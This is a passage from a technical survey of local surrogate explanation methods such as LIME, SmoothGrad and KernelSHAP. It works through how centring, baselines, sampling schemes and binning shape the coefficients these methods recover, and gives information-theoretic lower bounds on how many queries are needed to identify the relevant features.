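The surrogate in the theorem's statement has no intercept. Its coefficient is 2.503 when fitted to the samples at 2.9 and 3.1, which is close to the model's coefficient. The two are close only because the model has a single feature and no intercept.

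With several features, leaving out the intercept removes only part of the error. In a very small neighbourhood, the surrogate must satisfy θ̂ᵀx0 = f(x0), or its predictions would all be off by a fixed amount. The model's coefficients satisfy the same equation, so the error θ̂ − φ(x0) must be perpendicular to x0. If the samples cover every direction equally, the surrogate matches the gradient as closely as this constraint allows, and its error is the part of Jᵀx0 perpendicular to x0.

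That part can be all of Jᵀx0. A model with coefficients (3 + x₂, 1 − x₁) uses (7, −1) at the point (2, 4). There Jᵀx0 is (−4, 2), which is perpendicular to (2, 4). The surrogate returns (3, 1) with or without an intercept, because the model makes the same predictions as one with constant coefficients (3, 1).

If the coefficients have Lipschitz constant L, the length of Jᵀx0 is at most L‖x0‖. Standardising the features to mean 0 and variance 1 doesn't necessarily make this bound small. With 65 standardised features, a typical input has a length of about √65, or 8, so the error can be as large as about 0.8 even when L = 0.1.

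### Shifting the query

Researchers use "centring" to mean shifting the query, subtracting a constant from the surrogate's features, or moving the origin inside the model. Only shifting the query removes x0ᵀφ(c_k) from the predictions, and it requires the user to set the features separately from the context.

A user with that much control can often also hold the context at c0, and recovery is then exact without any shift. Shifting the query is most useful when the user can choose the features but not the context, for instance because the bank's system automatically sets the context to the day's interest rate.

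The system may also reject the shifted queries. In the credit example, they describe applicants whose incomes and debts are 0.1 or −0.1. The user can avoid this by submitting x0 + u_k and x0 on the same day and subtracting the second prediction from the first. The difference is u_kᵀφ(c_k), the same as for a shifted query. Subtraction also cancels an intercept that depends on the context, which a shifted query doesn't, but it requires twice as many queries.

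In a self-explaining network, shifting the query also changes the coefficients. For example, if θ(x) = 1 + 0.5x, shifting the query from x = 3 to x = 0 moves the samples to around 0, where the surrogate's slope is 1. This matches the model's coefficient at 0, but its coefficient at 3 is 2.5.

### Centring the surrogate's features

A user can subtract x0 or the sample mean from the surrogate's features without changing the queries. If the surrogate has an intercept, this leaves every slope the same, so it cannot remove Jᵀx0. In the example, the slope is still 4.

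Centring the features makes the fit less sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, because it raises the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of (1, income, debt). For the applicant with income 4 and debt 1 and changes of ±0.1, subtracting the means raises this eigenvalue from 0.00056 to 0.01, about 18 times as large.

Local polynomial regression, a standard method for estimating a curve from nearby data points, uses the same kind of centring. It fits

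β0 + β1ᵀ(x_k − x0)

to the responses observed at x_k, with greater weight on closer points. Centring at the target point makes β0 the estimate of the function there and β1 the estimate of its gradient. The proof of the recovery theorem also uses x_k − x0, but it puts the shifted features into the model as well as into the surrogate.

Centring matters more when the surrogate includes squared terms, as in local polynomial regression. The function x + 0.5x² has a linear coefficient of 1, which is its slope at zero. The same function written in terms of u = x − 3 is 7.5 + 4u + 0.5u², and its linear coefficient is 4, the slope at x = 3. An analyst who reads the linear coefficient as the local slope therefore needs to centre the features at the point being explained.

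Dropping the intercept after subtracting x0 can cause large errors, even at a fixed context. Suppose the user keeps the debt at 1 and samples incomes of 4.1, 4.1 and 3.9 in the same district. The log-odds are 2.07, 2.07 and 1.93. A line through the origin fitted to the changes 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 has a slope of 0.221/0.03 = 7.4, although the true weight is 0.7. Fitting an intercept gives exactly 0.7. Subtracting the sample mean instead of x0 would also give 0.7 without an intercept, because a constant in the predictions doesn't change the weights fitted to features with mean zero.

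Subtracting x0 also doesn't correct for samples that lie mostly on one side of it. In the example with θ(x) = 1 + 0.5x, samples at 3 and 3.4 give a slope of 4.2, which is the gradient at 3.2. Eisenberg and colleagues prove a related bound on the prediction error of their local linear models. The bound contains the factor 1 + D/√λ, where D is the distance from the new case to the weighted mean of its neighbours and λ is the strength of the penalty on squared coefficients. With λ = 0.01, a distance of 0.5 makes the bound six times as large as at the mean.

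### Moving the model's origin

A developer can also build the model with features measured from a different origin m, so that its coefficients multiply x − m instead of x. The model with θ(x) = 1 + 0.5x predicts x + 0.5x², and the table shows three ways to write this function with a constant intercept.

| Origin m | Intercept | Coefficient on x − m | Coefficient at x = 3 | Surrogate's slope at x = 3 |
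| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 + 0.5x | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 + 0.5x | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 + 0.5x | 4 | 4 |

All three models make the same predictions, so a user who sees only predictions cannot tell which origin the developer chose. The difference between the surrogate's slope and the model's coefficient is now Jᵀ(x0 − m), which is zero if the origin is the explained point. But making it zero for every explained point requires a different version of the model for each one.

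When the context is separate from the features, changing the origin may be impossible without changing the predictions. Suppose the credit model's developer measures income and debt relative to an average applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2. Keeping the same weights and predictions would require an intercept of 0.5 + 3.5c, which is 0.5 in a rural district and 4 in an urban one. Zakrisson and Lindholm keep the intercept constant so that the coefficients capture as much of the structure as possible. A model of that kind cannot make the same predictions after the change, but a standard varying-coefficient model could, because its intercept can vary with the context.

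The networks in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* can also compensate for a shift in the features' origin, because their encoder produces an intercept along with the weights. Each dictionary entry has its own intercept and weights. If the origin moves by m, adding mᵀw to the intercept of each entry with weights w leaves the model's predictions and weights unchanged.

### Contributions and the choice of origin

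When the origin of the inputs changes, an ordinary neural network can compensate through the intercepts of its first layer. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only those intercepts. Both networks had 98.3% accuracy and the same gradients.

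However, multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gave different attributions for the two networks. A black pixel has the value 0 in the original images, so its product is always zero, but in the shifted images its value is −1. Kindermans and colleagues also showed how to choose a shift that makes this kind of attribution display an arbitrary picture, such as the hand-drawn cat in their example, without affecting the predictions.

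Even in a linear model, the product of a coefficient and a feature depends on where the feature is centred. In the credit example, the applicant's income contributes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the score when measured from zero, and 0.7 × (4 − 5) = −0.7 when measured from the average applicant's income. Both values are correct, since the applicant's income is above zero but below average.

Eisenberg and colleagues measure contributions from the average of the training data and report the remainder as a baseline. In the credit model, that baseline would be 1.9 for this applicant but 0.5 for a rural one, because the weights differ between districts. Comparing two applicants' contributions without their baselines would miss this difference. Explanations that mask features involve a similar choice of baseline.

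### Training penalties and the origin

Developers can reduce Jᵀx0 during training because they can see the coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise the difference ∇f(x) − θ(x). With raw features and no intercept, this difference equals Jᵀx, so the penalty depends on where the origin is as well as on how fast the coefficients change. For θ(x) = 1 + 0.5x, the coefficient changes at the same rate everywhere, but the length of Jᵀx is 1.5 at x = 3 and 0.05 at x = 0.1.

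In their experiments on standard tabular data sets, they standardise each feature using its mean and variance, which puts the average input at the origin. The coefficients can then change quickly near an average input with almost no penalty. This is a weakness if explanations are meant to be stable for typical cases, although a surrogate would still recover the coefficients well there because Jᵀx is small.

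Hammer and colleagues allow the intercept b(x) to vary, so the gradient becomes θ(x) + Jᵀx + ∇b(x). The surrogate recovers the weights if ∇b cancels Jᵀx. When the weights equal the derivatives of their target function, 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, Jᵀx is (x₂, x₁) and ∇b is (−x₂, −x₁), so the two terms cancel.

Training brings the weights close to the target's derivatives, though sometimes not every weight. When Hammer and colleagues used a more complex network, their penalty moved the weights at the test point from 0.488 and 0.702 to 0.567 and 0.904. The true derivatives there are 0.667 and 0.905, so the second weight was almost exact but the first was still 0.1 too low.

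## What does a surrogate recover from a model with no linear explanation inside it?

A surrogate fitted to an ordinary neural network or random forest has no φ(c0) to recover, but its coefficients still converge to definite values as the number of samples grows. These values depend on how the user draws the samples, and we can calculate them exactly for several common sampling schemes.

### Gaussian perturbations and the averaged gradient

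Suppose a model f has one feature. The user draws inputs a from a normal distribution with mean x0 and variance σ² and fits a line with an intercept to the outputs f(a). As the number of samples grows, the slope approaches the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, which is E[(a − x0) f(a)]/σ².

Stein's identity turns this into an average of derivatives. The normal density p satisfies p′(a) = −(a − x0)p(a)/σ², so integration by parts gives

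E[(a − x0) f(a)]/σ² = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = E[f′(a)].

This requires f to have no jumps and to grow slowly enough that f(a)p(a) vanishes far from x0. With several features and a covariance matrix Σ, the same steps show that the coefficients approach

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)],

which is the gradient averaged over the neighbourhood.

For f(x) = x³ at x0 = 0, the derivative is 3x², which averages 3σ² over the surrogate's samples. With σ = 0.5, the surrogate's slope is therefore 0.75, although the gradient at zero is 0. Users can't infer anything about that gradient from the slope unless they know more about the model. The function x³ − 0.75x has an average gradient of zero, so adding a multiple of it to the model leaves the slope at 0.75 but can change the gradient at zero by any amount.

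*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that users learn nothing new about an arbitrary function from common local explanation methods, but can learn something if they can assume that the function is simple or robust. Here, a bound M3 on the third derivative would be enough, because the averaged gradient would then differ from the gradient at x0 by at most M3σ²/2. For x³, M3 is 6 and M3σ²/2 is exactly 0.75.

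The surrogate's slope depends on the shape of the sampling distribution as well as its width. The table shows this slope for x³ at zero under three distributions, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Samples | Slope |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.75 |
| Evenly spread from −0.87 to 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Only −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

Each slope is still an average of gradients, but only with normally distributed samples is each gradient weighted by how often its input is sampled. Evenly spread samples give most weight to gradients near the centre and almost none to those at the edges.

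When a system reports probabilities, averaging the gradient can still recover the correct ratios between the weights. If the log-odds are linear, as in the credit model for a fixed district, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the weights, so its average is a single number times the weights. For the rural applicant, three queries on the probability scale made debt seem 2.7 times as important as income. Many normally distributed perturbations would give the correct ratio of 2.

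### Continuous LIME and SmoothGrad

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses Stein's identity to connect two methods that researchers had mostly studied separately. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients at inputs perturbed with Gaussian noise. Continuous LIME (C-LIME) fits an unweighted, unpenalised linear surrogate to the model's predictions at the same kind of inputs. The identity implies that both approach E[∇f(a)], the expected gradient over the perturbed inputs a, so a user who sees only predictions can obtain the same explanation as one who can compute gradients.

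They tested this on small neural networks trained on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. With σ = 1, the two explanations nearly agreed after about 100 perturbations. A smaller σ required fewer perturbations, although their theoretical bound on the number of samples grows as σ shrinks. The bound has to cover very irregular functions, whereas a smooth network is almost linear in a small neighbourhood.

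That bound also concerns a slightly different surrogate. Its proof uses the least-squares formula without an intercept, E[aaᵀ]⁻¹E[a f(a)], which doesn't equal the averaged gradient. For a model that always predicts 1, with x0 = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 0. Replacing the regressor a with a − x0 makes the formula equal the averaged gradient.

Agarwal and colleagues state that SmoothGrad and the surrogate are equivalent for any function, but this fails for functions with jumps. Suppose a model predicts 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and the input being explained is exactly at the threshold. SmoothGrad returns zero because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold. The surrogate's slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.80 for σ = 0.5 and 8.0 for σ = 0.05. A random forest's predictions change only at such jumps. The experiments used networks without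 jumps, so they could not have detected this failure.

In both cases, the surrogate recovers the gradient at x0 of a smoothed model F, where F(x0) is the average of f(a) over the normal distribution centred at x0. Differentiating F with respect to x0 moves the derivative onto the density and gives Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), which is the surrogate's coefficient vector. This step doesn't require f to be differentiable. If f has no jumps, the gradient of F is also the average of f's gradients over the same distribution.

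Smoothing makes explanations more stable. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, the averaged gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π) × G/σ, or about 0.80G/σ, whatever the number of features. This is the best possible constant, since f(x) = |x| attains it at zero. Agarwal and colleagues give G/(2σ), which is too small. For |x| with σ = 1, the averaged gradient is 0 at x = 0 and 0.080 at x = 0.1, but their bound allows a change of only 0.05. They equate the total variation distance between two distributions with the integral of the absolute difference of their densities, which is twice as large. Their conclusion that wider sampling gives more stable explanations still holds.

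### Masks and baselines

For images and text, LIME switches whole features on and off. A mask z contains a 1 for each feature that keeps its value x_j and a 0 for each feature that takes a baseline value b_j. For a linear model with weights w and intercept w0, the prediction is

f = w0 + Σ_j w_j b_j + Σ_j w_j (x_j − b_j) z_j.

This function is linear in the mask, so any surrogate fitted with an intercept and enough different masks recovers w_j(x_j − b_j) exactly, not w_j. The distance weights don't affect the result.

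For the credit applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the surrogate therefore returns contributions instead of weights. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are 2.8 for income and −0.8 for debt. They become −0.7 and 0.8 when the baseline is the average applicant (5, 2). A user who knows the baseline can recover a feature's weight by dividing its contribution by x_j − b_j, the feature's value minus its baseline, unless the feature equals its baseline.

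The intercept is essential here. *GLIME* (2023) writes LIME's objective for images with uniformly random masks and no intercept. Applying that formula as written, without distance weights or a penalty, to the credit example with the average applicant as baseline gives 0.57 for income and 2.07 for debt. With no intercept to absorb the baseline prediction of 1.9, the fit spreads it over the two coefficients.

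By default, LIME switches off an image patch by replacing it with its mean colour, though the user can choose a fixed colour such as black (*What does LIME really see in images?*, 2021). A patch of uniform colour already equals its mean, so switching it off this way changes nothing. If the model being explained is linear, LIME gives that patch a coefficient of zero, even if the model relies heavily on the patch's colour.

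When features interact, the coefficients also depend on how the user samples and weights the masks. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (2, 4) with a baseline of zero, the prediction is 8 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. If all four masks count equally, each coefficient is 4. If each switched-off feature reduces a mask's weight by a factor of e, each coefficient is 5.8. As the weights fall faster with distance from the original input, both coefficients approach 8, the drop in the prediction from switching off either feature.

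Some methods draw the baseline at random from a whole data set, which can hide the model's local behaviour. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, give the example of a model that predicts 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. They explain predictions at x₂ = 2 and draw baselines from a standard normal distribution.

When x₂ is replaced at random, learning that x₁ is positive raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 2. When x₂ is known, learning this raises the average from 2 to 8. The Shapley value of x₁ is the mean of these two increases, 3.75, whether x₁ is 0.01 or 3. LIME's attribution is also constant on each side of zero, although a small change in x₁ changes the prediction only near zero. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose drawing baselines near the explained point instead, which makes the attribution of x₁ shrink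 as x₁ moves away from zero.

They point out that a local linear fit can mislead in this example too. With normal perturbations of standard deviation 1, the averaged gradient for x₂ is 12P − 4, where P is the share of samples with positive x₁. This gradient is positive when x₁ is above −0.43, so between −0.43 and 0 the surrogate gives x₂ a positive coefficient even though raising x₂ lowers the prediction there.

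### Eight methods in one scheme

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight attribution methods as linear approximations that differ only in their neighbourhood and loss. The loss compares the surrogate's predictions or gradients with the model's. The last column of the table shows what each method returns when the model is linear with weights w and the baseline is zero.

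| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss compares | Result for a linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Predictions | w_j |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradients | w_j |
| Vanilla Gradients | Normal noise added, σ approaching 0 | Gradients | w_j |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients | w_j x_j |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled by a factor approaching 1 | Gradients | w_j x_j |
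| LIME | Masks, with more weight on those close to the full input | Predictions | w_j x_j |
| KernelSHAP | Masks, weighted to give Shapley values | Predictions | w_j x_j |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Predictions | w_j x_j |

Han and colleagues propose choosing methods that recover the model whenever it belongs to the surrogate's class. For continuous features, only the three methods with additive noise meet this criterion. The others fail because their surrogate takes the mask or scaling factor as input, while the model takes the perturbed features. Fitting the surrogate to the perturbed features would recover w.

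This repair doesn't always work for non-linear models, because masking tests each feature at only two values. The function sin(πx/2) is 0 at both x = 2 and the baseline x = 0, so the feature appears to have no effect under masking, even though the gradient at x = 2 is −1.57.

The criterion is reasonable for a user who wants weights, but w_j x_j is a valid attribution for a user who wants contributions relative to zero. Two methods in the table can therefore give different attributions for a perfectly linear model and both be correct.

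Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear surrogate can achieve over the whole input space. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because every surrogate has an error of at least d at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

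For x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, d is 0.25. The line 0.75x achieves it, while the tangent at zero is nearly perfect close to zero but wrong by 1 at the ends. The theorem means that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until the user has specified a neighbourhood. It still allows a surrogate that works well in all the neighbourhoods a particular user cares about.

### LIME for tabular data

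LIME's standard implementation for tabular data doesn't fit the scheme neatly because it bins each numerical feature at its quartiles in the training data. The surrogate's j-th input is 1 if a sample's j-th feature falls in the same bin as the explained point's, and 0 otherwise.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the surrogate's coefficients when the explained model is linear, using a simplified version of this procedure. They draw samples from a normal distribution with the mean μ and variance σ² of the training data, not from one centred at the explained point x0. The bins are the quantiles of this distribution. Each sample x_k has weight exp(−‖x_k − x0‖²/(2ν²)), where ν is the bandwidth, and the fit has no penalty.

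Multiplying the normal density by these weights gives another normal density. For feature j, its mean m and variance s² are

m = (ν²μ_j + σ²x0_j)/(ν² + σ²) and s² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²).

The features remain independent after weighting and the model is a sum over features. Each coefficient is therefore w_j times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside. Let A be the share of the reweighted distribution inside the bin, whose edges are q₋ and q₊, and let

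T = s/√(2π) × [ exp(−(q₊ − m)²/(2s²)) − exp(−(q₋ − m)²/(2s²)) ].

The average inside is m − T/A and the average outside is m + T/(1 − A), so

coefficient of feature j = −w_j T / (A(1 − A)).

The surrogate's coefficient for a feature is proportional to the model's weight, but the factor differs between features. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and LIME returned coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1. It correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients near zero. But it ranked x₁ above x₂ because of where the explained point lay within the bins, not because of the model.

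The factor can also be zero, because the two exponentials cancel when m is the midpoint of the bin. For example, suppose μ = 0, σ = 1, w_j = 10 and the explained value is 0.5, which lies in the bin from 0 to 0.674.

| Bandwidth ν | Average inside the bin | Average outside | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.204 | 1.27 |
| 0.69 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.348 | 0.462 | −1.14 |

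As the bandwidth narrows, the weighted samples move up towards 0.5, and more of those outside the bin lie above it. The coefficient falls to zero and then changes sign, although the model's weight stays at 10. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, reducing ν from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation, while the first kept a clearly nonzero coefficient.

The surrogate's prediction at the explained point is also generally wrong. All its inputs equal 1 there, so it predicts the model's value at the weighted average of the bin. In the example with ν = 1, that average is 0.331 instead of 0.5, an error of 10 × (0.331 − 0.5) = −1.7. More samples don't reduce this error, because the surrogate must give the same prediction for every value in the bin. Errors from different features may cancel.

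### Which findings hold under the default settings

The default implementation differs from this simplified version in two ways that matter. It chooses a bin uniformly at random for each feature and then draws a value within it, using that bin's own mean and variance. Its distance weights depend only on how many features fall outside the explained point's bins, not on how far away they are. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed this version and found that a linear model's coefficients approach

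w_j × (mean of the explained point's bin − average of the other bins' means).

The coefficient for feature j no longer depends on the bandwidth, because all samples outside the bin have the same relative weight in the average. Under the default settings, a poor bandwidth therefore cannot reduce the coefficient of a feature in a linear model to zero, but the number of bins can. Suppose the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model's weight on the feature is 1 and the explained value is 1. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the coefficient is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five bins, the value lies in the central bin. The mean of that bin and the average of the others are both 0, so the coefficient is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg saw all ten coefficients of a linear model nearly vanish in this way.

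The coefficient's sign can also depend on which bin contains the explained value. With four bins, a value of −1 gives a coefficient of −3.33 and a value of 9 gives 10, although the weight is 1 in both cases. As with masks, the coefficient is a weight times a distance from a baseline, which here is the other bins. LIME lets users turn off binning, which removes the problem for linear models because the surrogate is then linear in the same features as the model.

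Other findings don't depend on these settings. In both versions, the coefficients for a linear model are proportional to its weights. The surrogate's local error also persists, because two points in the same bins always get the same explanation. A feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, even if the model is non-linear.

For non-linear models, the bandwidth matters under the default settings too. Garreau and von Luxburg found that one of LIME's coefficients for a model trained on wine data changed sign as the bandwidth varied. In a random forest experiment in *Regional Explanations* (2026), switching between two bandwidths reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's coefficients. The same paper shows LIME giving a non-zero score to a feature that the model uses only away from the explained points. This does not contradict the result on unused features, which covers only features that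 the model ignores everywhere LIME samples.

### Six ways of sampling around the same points

Real features are often correlated, but LIME's sampler for tabular data ignores this. For a linear model without binning, the correlation does not affect the recovered weights, but for other models it can change which feature ranks first. Take f(x) = x₁x₂² at (0, 0), with normal perturbations of variance 1 and correlation ρ. The surrogate's coefficients equal the averaged gradient, (1, 2ρ). With ρ = 0.9, they are 1 and 1.8, so the second feature seems more important. If the user samples the features independently, they are 1 and 0.

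*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* measured such effects on the Adult data set of US census records. The model was a random forest with six features: age, weekly hours, work class, marital status, occupation and relationship. The study explained 250 predictions, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data. It fitted every surrogate using LIME's weighted regression with binning turned off.

The reference scheme, joint sampling, drew complete records from the 150 training records nearest to each explained point. One alternative repeated this draw. Three others independently shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns, or all columns, which preserves each feature's values but breaks the links between features. The last alternative was LIME's own sampler.

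| Sampling scheme | Top-ranked feature changed | Mean distance from reference coefficients | Squared error on nearby held-out records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint sampling (reference) | – | – | 0.0064 |
| Joint sampling, repeated | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 |
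| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 |

Repeating the draw changed the top feature in 8.0% of cases through random variation alone, so breaking the links between features accounts for only part of the 16.4% to 20.4%. Shuffling hardly affected the error on held-out records, so a user could not have chosen between these explanations by comparing their accuracy.

The 90.0% for LIME's own sampler is harder to interpret. That sampler draws from the whole training population rather than from 150 neighbours, adds normal noise to numerical features, and ignores the links between features. The study changed all of these at once, so their separate contributions are unknown. The shuffling results suggest that ignoring the links explains only a small part of the result. A separate check flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 4.2% under joint sampling. The held-out records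 were also neighbours of the explained point, which favours the schemes that sample from neighbours.

A random forest has no true coefficients, so the study could measure only how much the explanations changed, not which were correct. It also used a single data set. Even so, more samples would not remove all of the large change under LIME's sampler, because the explanations converge to a different limit under each sampling scheme. The sampling distribution is therefore part of the definition of what the surrogate recovers.

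In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) argue that users should therefore start from the question they want to answer. A customer refused credit may want a comparison with similar customers whose applications succeeded, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. These questions call for different samples. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend reporting the perturbation distribution and the baseline with every attribution. Among normal perturbations, a slope of 0.75 for x³ at zero is correct only when σ = 0.5.

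## How many queries are needed to find the features that matter?

A surrogate's coefficients stabilize as the number of samples grows, but a user whose model takes a lot of compute to run can't take many samples. A prompt to a language model may contain hundreds of words, and each masked version requires another run of the model. Often the user only wants to know which few features matter. Information theory gives a minimum number of queries for this task, however the user analyzes the outputs.

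### Choosing 5 features out of 100

Suppose that 5 of a model's 100 features matter and that every set of 5 is equally likely. There are 75,287,520 such sets. The user's uncertainty about which set matters, measured as entropy, is the base-2 logarithm of this number, or about 26.2 bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

Each query submits a mask, which keeps some features and replaces the others with a baseline. If the five relevant features each have a coefficient of 1 and the baseline prediction is zero, the answer is the number of relevant features that the mask keeps, from 0 to 5. Ten queries can produce at most 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 different sequences of answers, which is fewer than the number of possible sets of five features, so the user needs at least 11 queries.

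The mutual information between the set S and the answers Y is the average amount by which the answers reduce the uncertainty about S:

I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y),

where H(S) is the entropy before the queries and H(S | Y) is what remains afterwards. An answer with six possible values gives at most log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and it gives that much only if all six are equally likely. If the user fixes the masks in advance, the best ones keep half the features. The answer is then 2 or 3 in 64% of cases, and it gives 2.17 bits. This raises the minimum to 13 queries.

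Testing one feature at a time is much less efficient. A mask that keeps a single feature returns 0 in 95% of cases, so it gives only 0.29 bits of information, and the user needs at least 92 such masks.

Some systems return less information than a count. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, discuss group testing, in which each answer shows only whether a group contains at least one relevant item. Each answer gives at most 1 bit, or at most 0.5 bits if a random 11% of the answers are wrong.

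| What the user observes | Most information per query, in bits | Minimum number of queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact count, any masks | 2.58 | 11 |
| Exact count, masks fixed in advance | 2.17 | 13 |
| Count with Gaussian noise, signal-to-noise ratio 10 | 1.73 | 16 |
| Yes or no | 1 | 27 |
| Yes or no, 11% of answers wrong | 0.5 | 53 |
| Exact count, masks that keep one feature | 0.29 | 92 |

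### Noisy answers and Fano's inequality

With Gaussian noise, the limit in the third row follows from a property of the normal distribution: it has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. If the signal has variance v and the noise has variance σ², an answer therefore gives at most

½ log₂((v + σ²)/σ²) = ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits.

For a signal-to-noise ratio v/σ² of 10, this is 1.73 bits. In the example, masks that keep half the features give counts with a variance of 1.2, so a ratio of 10 corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.35.

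Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a probability of error. Suppose the user guesses the set from the answers and is wrong with probability P. To resolve the remaining uncertainty, we could ask whether the guess is right and, if it isn't, which of the other N − 1 sets is the true one. This gives

H(S | Y) ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(N − 1),

where H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is at most 1 bit. Replacing H₂(P) by 1 and N − 1 by N, and using H(S | Y) = log₂ N − I(S; Y), we get

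P ≥ 1 − (I(S; Y) + 1)/log₂ N.

Ten noisy queries give at most 17.3 bits, so by Fano's inequality the error probability is at least 1 − 18.3/26.2 = 0.30. Identifying the features without error would require all 26.2 bits, and therefore at least 16 queries. With 15 queries, the sharper form of the inequality still gives an error probability of at least 0.6%.

A user who needs to find only four of the five features needs less information. Any guess of five features shares at least four with 476 of the 75,287,520 possible sets, so the user has to resolve only log₂(75,287,520/476) = 17.3 bits, which takes at least 10 queries. The saving is usually smaller in large problems. Scarlett and Cevher show that allowing a user to miss a fraction of the relevant items reduces the minimum number of queries by only about that fraction.

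### Explanation as communication

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) apply this reasoning to LIME and KernelSHAP. They treat the explanation as a message, the masks as inputs to a noisy channel, the model's predictions as the channel's outputs, and the fitting method as a decoder. The explanation rate R is the entropy of the message divided by the number of queries, T. The capacity C is the average information one query gives about the coefficient vector Φ with the best way of drawing masks.

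Their main theorem is a strong converse. If R is greater than C, the probability of error is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so it approaches 1 as T grows, however the user chooses the masks or analyses the answers. Fano's inequality alone gives a weaker bound. In the noise-free example, eight queries lead to at most 6⁸ = 1,679,616 different guesses, so the user is right at most 2.2% of the time, while Fano's inequality shows only that the user is right at most 83% of the time.

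The published proof has a gap. The information in the masks Z and answers Y is a sum over the queries:

I(S; Y, Z) = Σ_t [ I(S; Z_t | past) + I(S; Y_t | Z_t, past) ].

Karakaya and Ercetin drop the term I(S; Z_t | past) because it can't be negative, and conclude that the total is at most the sum of the remaining terms. But dropping a non-negative term can't increase a sum, so this step gives a lower bound where the proof needs an upper bound. It is valid only if the dropped term is zero. Their proof lets the masks depend on the explanation itself, so the term can be large. For example, someone who already knew the five features could submit a mask that keeps exactly those five, which would reveal the set before the model returned any output.

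Real users choose masks without knowing the explanation, so for them the term is zero. Scarlett and Cevher prove the required bound for this case, including masks that depend on earlier answers. They also warn that the possible sets may no longer be equally likely once we know which mask the user chose, so a limit on the bits per query must hold for every distribution over the sets. The limit of log₂ 6 bits does, but a capacity calculated from the original distribution might not.

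The exponential rate in the theorem also needs separate support. Karakaya and Ercetin take it from a theorem about channels with discrete inputs and outputs, whereas answers with Gaussian noise are continuous. Fano's inequality covers continuous answers but gives only the weaker conclusion.

### How the minimum grows with the number of features

Karakaya and Ercetin use the converse to derive two lower bounds on the number of queries. In both, C_max is the most information that a single mask can give.

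- To find all d coefficients, each between −B and B, at resolution δ: T > (d/C_max) log₂(B/δ).
- To find only which k of the d features matter: T > (k/C_max) log₂(d/k).

The sparse bound approximates the entropy as k log₂(d/k), which gives 13 queries for finding 5 features out of 100 at 1.73 bits per query. The exact entropy is 4.6 bits higher and gives 16. Karakaya and Ercetin use the difference between the sparse bound and the bound for all the coefficients to explain why LIME, which looks for a few features, can succeed with fewer queries than KernelSHAP, which estimates all the coefficients.

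Their conclusion that the dense bound grows at least linearly with d assumes that C_max stays constant. If the coefficients are independent with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a mask that keeps every feature gives 6.6 bits for 100 features and 10.0 bits for 10,000. With B/δ = 100, the bound then rises from 100 queries to about 6,700, which is less than the hundredfold rise in the number of features. Ordinary least squares still needs at least d queries.

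The sparse bound has the same weakness, because the signal also gets stronger as the number of relevant features grows. Jin, Kim and Rao (2010) show in *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals* that if the coefficients stay within fixed limits and d grows at least as fast as k^(log k), the number of queries needed is of order (k log d)/log k. This is smaller than k log(d/k) by a factor of about log k.

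### Finding 2 features out of 12

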